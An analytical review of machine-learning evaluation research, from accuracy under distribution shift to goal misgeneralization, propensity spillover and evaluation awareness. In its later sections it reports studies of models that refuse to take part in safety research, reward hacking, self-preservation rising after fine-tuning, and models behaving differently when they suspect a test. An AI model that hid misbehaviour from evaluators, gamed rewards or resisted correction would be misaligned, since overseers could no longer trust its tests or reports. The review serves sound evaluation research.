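Real fog scores turn out to be surprisingly close to the invented ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy under a shift. Before plotting the results, they converted both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the models then fell close to a straight line:

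$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx c + s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{base}})$$

The intercept c and slope s belong to the shift, and each model differs only in its place on the line. Some of the fits were as follows, where R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that base accuracy explains (CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories):

| Base data | Shifted data | R² |
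|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along, but not off, the line relating accuracy on clear CIFAR-10 pictures to accuracy in artificial fog. A single trait, θ, is therefore nearly enough to account for both accuracies. Only 1% of the variation is left for a separate fog trait, and some of that must be sampling error.

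Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for a very simple case. Suppose two classes of picture are each scattered evenly around their own centre in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the scatter by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. A linear classifier relies on one direction in this space, and because there are so many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to that direction and barely affects any classifier. The slope of the line is then α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% base accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

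This theory also predicts that the line should fail when an attacker perturbs inputs in exactly the direction a classifier relies on, or when a model has already learned something about the shift from other training data and so does better than the line predicts.

The line also failed in several of their experiments. When they added equal amounts of random noise in every direction to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, it was 0.93. An evaluator could reasonably call both perturbations "noise", but only the first revealed large differences between networks that base accuracy didn't predict. On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy on data like their training data ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two possible answers, to 95% at a new hospital.

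### When better base accuracy makes things worse

Higher base accuracy can also go with lower accuracy under a shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the standard example of a model trained mostly on pictures of cows on pasture and camels on sand, which learns to label any animal on grass a cow. Relying on grass improves accuracy on similar pictures, but the models that rely on it most will do worst on pictures of camels in a field.

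Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real cases of this. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher base accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern became obvious when they added versions trained to each rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets.

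A single trait can produce an inverse relation between two scores. If reliance on grass raises one score and lowers the other in strict proportion, one θ explains both, with a positive loading on the base test and a negative loading on the shifted one. But Teney and colleagues saw both rising and falling trends among versions of the same network, which a single straight line can't describe.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many datasets show a rising line because they don't contain the harmful changes that researchers want to test for. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading features, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line.

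This is a good objection to using such a dataset to show that a model doesn't rely on grass. It's weaker when a wildlife charity wants to know how well a classifier works with cameras in new places, because pictures from new places are a fair test of that even if the models' scores fall on a straight line. The argument could also become circular, because evaluators who rejected every dataset that showed the line would inevitably find that robustness differs from base accuracy. To avoid this, a designer needs some reason to expect a harmful change before looking at the models' scores. The paper suggests, among other things, using natural interventions such as a pandemic.

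A rising line can also hide a falling one. Suppose a test set has two parts:

| | Base accuracy | First part (60% of the test) | Second part (40% of the test) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 64% |

Model 2 looks better under the shift, but it does worse on two fifths of the pictures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that searches widely used datasets for parts like this, where the model that looks better does worse. In some datasets, models with higher base accuracy did worse on more than half of the test set. Such a search will always find some examples by chance, so the result is most convincing where there are many examples and they share something recognisable, as the paper reports.

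### How many dimensions remain?

If base accuracy doesn't explain everything, the remainder could be one general kind of robustness or many specific ones. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 39 image classifiers and eight robustness datasets, which gave 23 metrics in total. Their analysis had four steps:

1. For each metric, fit a straight line that predicts a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy.
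2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the amount by which each model does better or worse than expected.
3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of metrics that account for most of the remaining variation.
4. Shuffle each metric's scores among the models 1,000 times, to see how large the components would be if the metrics were unrelated.

Only the first component was clearly larger than expected by chance. On this evidence, the datasets, despite their different names, measure base accuracy plus roughly one other thing.

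The analysis doesn't identify what the component measures. It could be a general ability to cope with unfamiliar pictures. But many of the 39 models had trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, and Djolonga and colleagues found separately that more training data improved results on all the robustness datasets. So the component might mostly separate models by how much data they trained on. It's also hard to detect a weak second component with only 39 models. Results from the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested don't easily fit a single dimension, because robustness to corruptions was almost unrelated to effective robustness (accuracy beyond what base accuracy predicts) on ObjectNet.

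A larger study gave a more complicated answer. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, started with nine network architectures, trained more than 31,000 versions of them further on various datasets, and tested them on 172 pairs of base and shifted data. They then used factor analysis on several kinds of score, and kept four factors:

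- accuracy on base data, together with accuracy on artificially corrupted data and under attack;
- a factor that appears only in scores on naturally shifted data;
- calibration, meaning whether a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- demographic disparity, a measure of how differently a network treats groups within the data.

Scores on corrupted data were almost unrelated to the second factor. For these networks, a corruption suite seems to have mostly remeasured base accuracy.

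I'd be cautious about reading the factor for natural shifts as a trait of robustness, although it looks like one. Wenzel and colleagues averaged each network's scores over all the available shifted datasets before the analysis, so the analysis couldn't have revealed separate factors for, say, new hospitals and new drawing styles. The networks had also trained on different datasets, and some shifts are much more severe than others, so part of this factor may reflect differences between datasets.

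Results on the separate pairs of datasets don't suggest one general trait either. Wenzel and colleagues saw four patterns: shifted accuracy that rose linearly with base accuracy, networks with the same base accuracy but very different shifted accuracy, networks that all failed under the shift, and no clear relation. In the second pattern, the ranking of the networks seemed largely random from one pair to another. If some networks were generally more robust, the same ones should have ranked highest each time.

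But they also found that accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was the best predictor of accuracy on a new one, and added information beyond base accuracy. So something seems to carry over from one shift to another within a task, though it may be narrower than "robustness".

### Does robustness come from mastering the task?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that language models have hardly any robustness trait separate from task performance. They gave 9 models 100 questions from each of 6 datasets and presented each question in 24 ways, with changes such as new wording, different worked examples and random added text. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. They conclude that models become robust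 on a task as they master it, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

That analysis has 54 points, each for one model on one dataset. Much of the variation is between easy datasets and hard ones. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97% and was robust on 81% to 94% of the questions. On much harder questions, both figures were lower. This is good evidence that models are less robust on harder tasks, but weaker evidence about whether two models with the same score on the same task are equally robust.

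Some pairs of models that perform about equally well clearly differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within 1 point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, chance would seldom produce such a gap. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge differences like this but consider them modest compared with the overall trend. They are right about the trend, but a buyer usually has to choose between models for one task, so the differences between models on that task matter most.

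Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions, since a model that answers every question correctly in all 24 versions is perfectly consistent. The paper compares the results with a baseline in which every version of a question has the same, independent chance of success, and all the models were far more consistent than that. But a model that always gets the easy 90% of questions right and guesses on the rest will be consistent on at least 90% of them and easily beat the baseline, without being robust in any meaningful sense.

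Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also suggest that different kinds of perturbation are largely equivalent, because the choice between them had little effect on average performance. In the one-factor equation, this means that the values of μ_a were similar, but the loadings could still differ. Two perturbations could each lower scores by 5 points on average and still rank the models differently, if one mainly affected small models and the other mainly affected models that had seen few worked examples in training.

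### The models in the sample

All these results depend on which models the researchers compared. Factor analysis uses the variation among a particular group of models, so the same tests can produce different factors for a different group. Djolonga and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for another set of models.

The strength of the relation depends partly on the range of ability in the group. Suppose accuracy in fog scatters around its line with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a varied group, the accuracies that the line predicts might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and base accuracy then explains 10² / (10² + 1²), or 99%, of the variation in fog accuracy. Among a few of the best models, the predictions might have a standard deviation of only 1 point. Base accuracy would then explain just half of the variation, even with the same scatter around the line. Miller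 and colleagues included simple methods and half-trained networks, so their group was very varied. Someone choosing between the three best classifiers on the market would see a much weaker relation.

Mixing different kinds of models can have the opposite effect and create a factor. For example, half the models might have trained only on photographs and average 60% on both sketches and clip art, while the other half trained on web images and average 90% on both. If the two scores are unrelated within each half, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, their correlation across the whole group is 15² / (15² + 5²), or 0.9. A factor analysis would find a strong "robustness to artwork" factor. But once an evaluator knows what kind of data a model trained on, knowing its sketch score doesn't help predict its clip art score.

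Miller and colleagues found something similar with wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.88), and networks trained from scratch followed another (R² = 0.54). On the satellite images, both kinds of network followed the same line, so pretraining created an extra difference between models on only one of the two datasets.

Teney and colleagues show most clearly that the relation between base accuracy and accuracy under shift can depend on which models are compared and how they are grouped. Wenzel and colleagues had tested Camelyon17 and seen networks with nearly the same base accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. They reported no inverse relations on any dataset. When Teney and colleagues kept only their own ordinary classifiers with 10 passes of training and plotted all ten original networks on one graph, the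 inverse relation disappeared and the graph looked like the one from Wenzel and colleagues. The trade-off appeared only when they included classifiers from different stages of training and looked at each original network separately.

Models also aren't independent of each other the way people in a psychology study usually are. The 39 classifiers in the study by Djolonga and colleagues came from 12 groups of related models, some of which differed only in size or training data. Five versions of one network provide less evidence about networks in general than five unrelated networks do.

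### Three factors among 19 propensities

Researchers have recently applied factor analysis to a language model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as flattering the user or seeking power. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, deliberately increased one propensity at a time and measured what happened to the others. They call these side effects "spillover". They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before the training that turns it into an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They changed the models' behaviour in four ways:

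- a written instruction at the start of the conversation;
- eight examples of the behaviour in the prompt;
- supervised fine-tuning, or further training on 50 example answers;
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers showing the behaviour.

Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each of 24 propensities. Hunter and colleagues used the 19 that correspond most directly to ideas in human psychology for the factor analysis. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation:

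| Factor | Highest loadings | Other propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Self-importance | narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83 | power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| Care | agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83 | punitiveness −0.68, spitefulness −0.44 |
| Principle | honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78 | rule-based ethics 0.75 |

(The short names are only for convenience. Hunter and colleagues name each factor after its highest loadings, and warn that such a label doesn't imply a shared construct.)

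To check whether the factors were the same in all three models, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two lists of loadings, λ and λ′:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_a \lambda_a \lambda'_a}{\sqrt{\sum_a \lambda_a^2 \,\sum_a \lambda_a'^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists have the same pattern. By convention, psychologists treat two factors as the same when the value is at least 0.85. Here, every factor in every model reached at least 0.92 when compared with the other two models. With shuffled data, 95% of the values were below 0.58.

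This is an impressive replication, and much stronger evidence than a shared heading such as "weather". But the analysis compared 73 to 89 altered versions of each model, so it shows which propensities change together when researchers alter a model, not which ones go together across different companies' models. Narcissism and power-seeking could rise together whenever somebody retrains Qwen and still be unrelated across twenty commercial assistants. Borsboom and his colleagues warned against inferring processes within one person from differences between people, and the reverse inference needs just as much evidence.

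The three replications also had a lot in common. Two of the models are versions of the same Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned all three on the same example answers, for the same list of target behaviours, and tested them with the same questions and the same judge. Hunter and colleagues point out that examples of one behaviour always carry hints of others. If the examples of narcissism also sounded power-hungry, every model that learned from them would become both more narcissistic and more power-hungry. The researchers tried to limit this by removing or rewriting questions that also measured other propensities, but they can't fully separate the effect of the examples from the properties of the models.

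Spillover also depended on the training method. The spillover from fine-tuning in one model had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the spillover from fine-tuning in the other two, but only 0.42 with the spillover from GRPO. So fine-tuning a different model on the same examples is a better guide to what fine-tuning will do to a model than using reinforcement learning on that model. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the factors describe a fixed structure inside each model. When Hunter and colleagues used only the fine-tuning runs that increased a propensity, the data supported just one or two factors, though this could be due to the smaller sample of 14 to 18 runs per model.

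Some of the side effects ran mostly in one direction. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59 standard units, but training it to be narcissistic hardly changed its honesty and humility (−0.08). Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. The one-factor equation doesn't predict this asymmetry, but it can accommodate it if one kind of training changes θ and the other changes only e, the part specific to a single propensity.

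Almost any fine-tuning also changed the models in characteristic ways, whatever its target. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was towards the base version, as if the extra training had partly undone its assistant training. Hunter and colleagues subtracted the average spillover of each method before the factor analysis. This removes the typical change, but some runs may have moved further towards the base version than others. Propensities that differ between the assistant and its base version would then be correlated across runs, even if no trait connects them.

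In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues looked for the factors inside a model by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on 24 propensities and recording how its internal activity changed. They had found six factors in its behaviour at that stage, but only one, empathy, reappeared in the activity more clearly than expected by chance. Propensities that were opposites in behaviour didn't correspond to opposite changes inside the model. This experiment didn't test the final three factors, but its results don't support the idea that each behavioural factor has a matching cause in the network.

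### What a factor is good for

People can use a factor without settling whether it is real in Borsboom's sense. If the factor also appears in new models and predicts results on new tests, it saves work. For example, losses in other models followed the corruption groups that Laugros and colleagues found, so an evaluator with little time could reasonably test one or two corruptions from each group. The result from Wenzel and colleagues is useful in the same way, because a network that does unexpectedly well in two new domains is more likely to do well in a third domain in the same task.

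The loadings show roughly how accurate such a prediction can be. When all the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and share only one factor, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. For narcissism and power-seeking, this is 0.86 × 0.81, or about 0.70, so a model's score on one would explain about half the variance in the other. A developer could use such predictions to decide which side effects to check first, but would still need to check them.

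Claims about causes need a different kind of evidence. Suppose tolerance of glare explains the classifiers' scores in low sun and spray. A change that improves this tolerance should then improve both scores, and the gain in spray should be about 80% of the gain in low sun. If a developer trains classifier B on pictures with low sun and only the low-sun score improves, the training may have affected something specific to low sun. One such result doesn't rule out a shared trait, but if every method that improves one score leaves the other unchanged, the trait explains nothing a developer can use.

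An evaluator can also report a "weather score" as an index, without claiming that it measures a trait. Social scientists can similarly combine income, education and occupation into an index of socioeconomic status without assuming that a hidden quantity causes all three. The fog, snow and frost scores in such an index don't need to rise and fall together, but a high index is no reason to expect a good score on a kind of weather that the evaluator left out.

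Even a well-replicated set of factors can be a poor replacement for the original tests. In the propensity study, self-preservation had a loading of only −0.07 on its assigned factor, so a developer who replaced the 19 tests with the three factor scores would learn almost nothing about it. That developer could easily miss a rise in self-preservation, which was the worrying propensity that most often rose when the researchers trained models towards harmless propensities. For example, training a model to claim that it was sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard units.

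## Which axes test whether trained values and behaviour carry over?

The propensity study examined which of a model's tendencies change together when researchers retrain it. Developers also need to know whether the tendencies they trained for, such as honesty or following instructions, will persist in conditions that training didn't include. Axes that work well for testing accuracy can be a poor guide to this. Adding fog to a picture of a lorry doesn't change the correct label, but whether a model should follow an instruction can depend on who gave it and what the instruction would lead to. Several motives can also explain the same good behaviour in training, and a language model may detect that it is being tested.

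### Two goals that agree in training

In the video game CoinRun, a player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. But "get the coin" and "move right" lead to the same actions on all these levels, so success in training couldn't show which goal the agents had learned.

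To tell whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, an evaluator has to vary the coin's position. Varying the enemies and obstacles wouldn't have helped, because the training levels were generated by an algorithm and so were already very diverse. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

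Suppose an agent behaves in a certain way, τ, in test condition c. The strength of the evidence for goal R₁ over goal R₂ is the ratio:

$$\Lambda_c = \frac{P(\tau \mid R_1, c)}{P(\tau \mid R_2, c)}$$

With the coin in its usual place, the ratio is 1, and more tests won't change it. Moving the coin changes the ratio, but an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result could be mistaken for partial success. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may just come from avoiding lava and monsters.

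Suppose any agent that ignores the coin gets it 55.5% of the time, and one that wants it would get it 95% of the time. Getting the coin once then favours "wants the coin" by only 1.7 to 1 (95/55.5), while missing it once favours "ignores the coin" by about 9 to 1 (44.5/5). An evaluator therefore learns much more from a miss than from a hit, and needs the 55.5% base rate to interpret either.

Moving the coin still doesn't distinguish between some pairs of goals. The coin had always been next to a wall in training, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which fits "move right" better. The agent's critic, a component that estimates how promising a situation is, gave its highest values just before the wall, so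 it had learned something different from the component that chooses actions. As with corruptions, an evaluator can only test for goals that somebody has thought of.

A low score doesn't by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may simply have got stuck. Langosco and colleagues count the two kinds of failure separately, and also give a formal test:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

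Here R ranges over possible goals, d ranges over fixed ways of reacting to each situation, and η is the prior probability of each. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new condition and p_agt is, on average, greater than p_dev. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of pursuing some goal was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. But useful priors over goals are hard to write down, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

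Sometimes the training reward fits more than one goal. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if the designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow objects. An evaluator therefore has to state the intended behaviour before running a test like this. Accuracy tests seldom need that step because their images are already labelled.

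Developers can remove the ambiguity by training on the separating condition. Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. After such training, evaluators can no longer use the coin's position to test how the agent resolves an ambiguity that training left open. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

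### Choosing the shifts that models fail

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for similar ambiguities in reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers. Each reward model has to pick which of two answers follows an instruction better. The researchers built 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. For each shift, they fine-tuned the model on a source dataset and tested it on a target dataset.

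Six of the categories contain "extreme" shifts, which just make the target very different from the source. The target might require a new skill, contain harder questions or better answers, use another language, or set the same questions in a work of fiction. The other two categories contain "probing" shifts, which test for particular mistakes, such as flattering the user or preferring shorter answers.

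The two types of shift give very different impressions of the same model. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B, an early open model, judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. But after training on ordinary instructions, it often preferred a disobedient answer if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. One probing shift uses science questions with an instruction to answer them wrongly. In ordinary training data, the accurate answer is also the one that follows the instruction. When this shift made the two conflict, the model tended to favour accuracy.

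Larger models generalized better across the extreme shifts but, on average, no better across the probing ones. A developer who tested only the extreme shifts might have expected generalization failures to disappear as models grew. However, the models in this study differed in size by only about a factor of ten.

For the final benchmark, GENIES, Clymer and colleagues kept 15 shifts that were diverse and across which standard fine-tuning generalized poorly. The reason is sensible. LLaMA-30B was already close to its best possible accuracy on many of the others, and a shift that every method handles well can't distinguish between methods. But this way of choosing also affects which method looks best. The main score is called differential elicitation:

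$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

S is accuracy on the target after training on the source. Z is the accuracy of a simple rule that picks whichever answer the untuned model finds more predictable. T estimates the best accuracy the model could reach, based on training it with examples like those in the target. Here are the average scores for standard fine-tuning and for mass mean shift, a method that looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to good answers:

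| Method | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts | The 15 chosen shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| Mass mean shift | 7% | 14% | 12% |

The 15 shifts are nine extreme and six probing ones. If Clymer and colleagues had drawn nine extreme and six probing shifts at random, the expected averages would be about 8% for standard fine-tuning and 10% for mass mean shift. The actual gap between the methods is 8 points instead of 2. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because they looked for shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly and didn't do the same for mass mean shift. ResNet-50 has the same disadvantage on ImageNet-A.

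Selecting for difficulty can also select for doubtful labels. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% on a dataset where the task is to guess which of two online comments got more upvotes. That dataset is the target of one of the 15 shifts. The benchmark is therefore reasonable for developing fixes for known failures, but not for estimating how often reward models fail in general.

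### A motive that 164 examples could override

Before training a model as an assistant, some developers try to shape its motives by continuing its general training on documents that describe the rules or character they want. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how well the effects survive later training.

Their models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first trained on documents about a charter that ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year. Others trained on documents about choosing the cheapest crew, and a control group trained on unrelated text. All of them then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the crew ranked first under the charter was also the cheapest. In the test, the top-ranked crew and the cheapest crew were different. The charter's rules don't involve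 cost, so the researchers could make the two motives agree or conflict by changing only the prices, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the assignments, or 164 examples, with ones where the motives conflicted and the answer favoured one of them. For the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, the share of test cases in which it chose the charter's crew was:

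| Earlier documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Cheapest crew | 5% | 0% | 38% |

(The shares include answers that the researchers couldn't parse, which were common in a few of the cells.)

Baines and colleagues say that the preference reverses in either direction, but comparison with the control group suggests a less even result. The charter documents raised charter choices by 53 points without conflicting examples, but by only 8 points when 2% of examples favoured the cheapest crew. The price documents lowered charter choices by 32 points without conflicting examples, and by 39 points when 2% favoured the charter. In that last case, the model chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% compared with 38%). So a few conflicting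 examples nearly erased the effect of the charter documents but not that of the price documents. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of this difference.

The other conditions also came from problems that Baines and colleagues expected in real training. For example, developers can't demonstrate every rule, so in one experiment the assignments demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five almost perfectly with or without the charter documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 53% of cases if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on a model that gave no written reasoning, it mostly chose the cheapest crew whether or not it had trained on the charter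 documents.

Price also served as a severity axis. Without conflicting examples, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. When 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew, the model chose the charter's crew far less often as the price rose. An evaluator who tested only a small price difference would have underestimated the damage from those examples.

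Questions about the charter would have missed almost all of the damage. The model that chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the one that chose it 13% of the time scored about the same on a quiz about the charter, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Rewording those questions wouldn't have helped, because the difference appeared only when the models had to choose a crew.

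Baines and colleagues also describe a mistake in their first version of the task. The charter sometimes left more than one crew to choose from, and the models then chose the cheapest. The task therefore didn't fully separate the two motives, which the researchers discovered only by testing a trained model. A designer can catch this earlier by checking that each motive leads to exactly one answer in every test case.

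### Effects on usefulness and on safety

In a second setting, Baines and colleagues taught models the rules of an invented programming language. The models got better at problems whose standard solution used rules that the fine-tuning examples hadn't shown, but they solved them without using those rules. Success at the task was therefore a misleading measure of whether the models followed the rules, though it was a valid measure of coding ability.

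*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found that some changes to a request that keep its meaning and barely affect a model's usefulness can greatly increase the model's harmful answers. So an axis that is valid for testing capability may not be valid for testing alignment. Even if accuracy on one set of rewordings predicts accuracy on others, refusals or honesty on that set might not predict refusals or honesty on the others, so an evaluator would have to check them separately.

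Accuracy and harmlessness also need to be scored separately. Suppose a perturbation lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88% and raises its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 10%. The average of the accuracy and harmlessness rates falls by only 5.5 points, even though harmful answers become ten times as common.

### When the model notices the test

A language model can also react to being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it predicts that an evaluator is watching, or badly because it infers that a simulation has no real consequences.

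Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r₁ when it takes a situation for a test and at rate r₀ when it takes it for real use. If w is the share of situations it takes for tests, its overall rate is:

$$r = w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_0$$

Suppose r₁ is zero, r₀ is 4%, and the model takes 90% of test cases but only 5% of real cases for tests. The evaluator would measure a rate of 0.4%, while users would experience a rate of 3.8%. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.4% without bringing the estimate closer to 3.8%.

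*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between incidental and strategic reasons why behaviour might depend on signs of a test. An incidental dependence may arise when a model has overfitted to regularities in test prompts, and a strategic one when it pursues different objectives in different contexts. The two look the same within the test. More varied training might fix an incidental dependence, but a strategic one could persist wherever the model can still recognise a test.

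"Test or use" is therefore an axis, and possibly the most important one for alignment, but the evaluator can't set it directly. The evaluator can change only the cues. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the researchers told models explicitly that they were in deployment. The probability that the models said they were in an evaluation was still between 15% and 55%. Giving no instruction led to similar or higher probabilities, and text in the style of AI researchers raised them by 13% to 27%. A condition called "deployment" may therefore fail to produce the belief it is supposed to test. (A model that answers "evaluation" when asked might not act on that answer otherwise.)

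Discarding the cases in which a model mentions a test isn't a safe correction either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what models represent internally about being tested from what they express, and reports that all the models it studied distinguished evaluation from deployment at some internal layers. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

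### Making a test harder to recognise

The UK AI Security Institute tried to find out which features of a test give it away. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They varied four factors:

- the purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency towards self-preservation;
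- the research activity, such as generating training data;
- whether the research would change or monitor the tested model itself or another one;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part, mostly because of the purpose of the research. Whether refusing is right depends on the developer's intentions, but the people who asked for the work can at least see a refusal.

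A model could suspect a test because of the task or because of the simulated environment, such as unconvincing replies from a user. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took coding tasks from their coworkers' real use of the programming assistant Claude Code and ran the same tasks in their simulation. When they showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test, the best model was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. On ordinary tasks, then, the environment provided few clues. But the models could distinguish the sabotage tests from real use. The Opus preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The corresponding figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

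Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable but needn't invalidate the test, because the same task would probably make the model suspicious in real use too. This seems right as long as the tasks match and the model has no other way to tell the test from real use. The argument is less reassuring about a model that waits to misbehave until it is very confident that nobody would catch it, a possibility that Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

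Their method also lets the model that runs the test go back and try a different approach when the tested model refuses or shows suspicion. This reduces visible suspicion, but they note that it may sometimes find a conversation where the suspicion is just harder to see.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid artificial prompts altogether. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They sampled the messages uniformly, so common situations get more weight than rare ones. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

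They also checked their predictions after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. On the subset where they could compare it with a standard set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. However, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

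The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

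This approach works best for misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for rare and severe cases. For example, the older model's conversations may never have included an opportunity to sabotage safety research. An evaluator then has to invent one, and its rarity is one of the cues a model can use to recognise a test.

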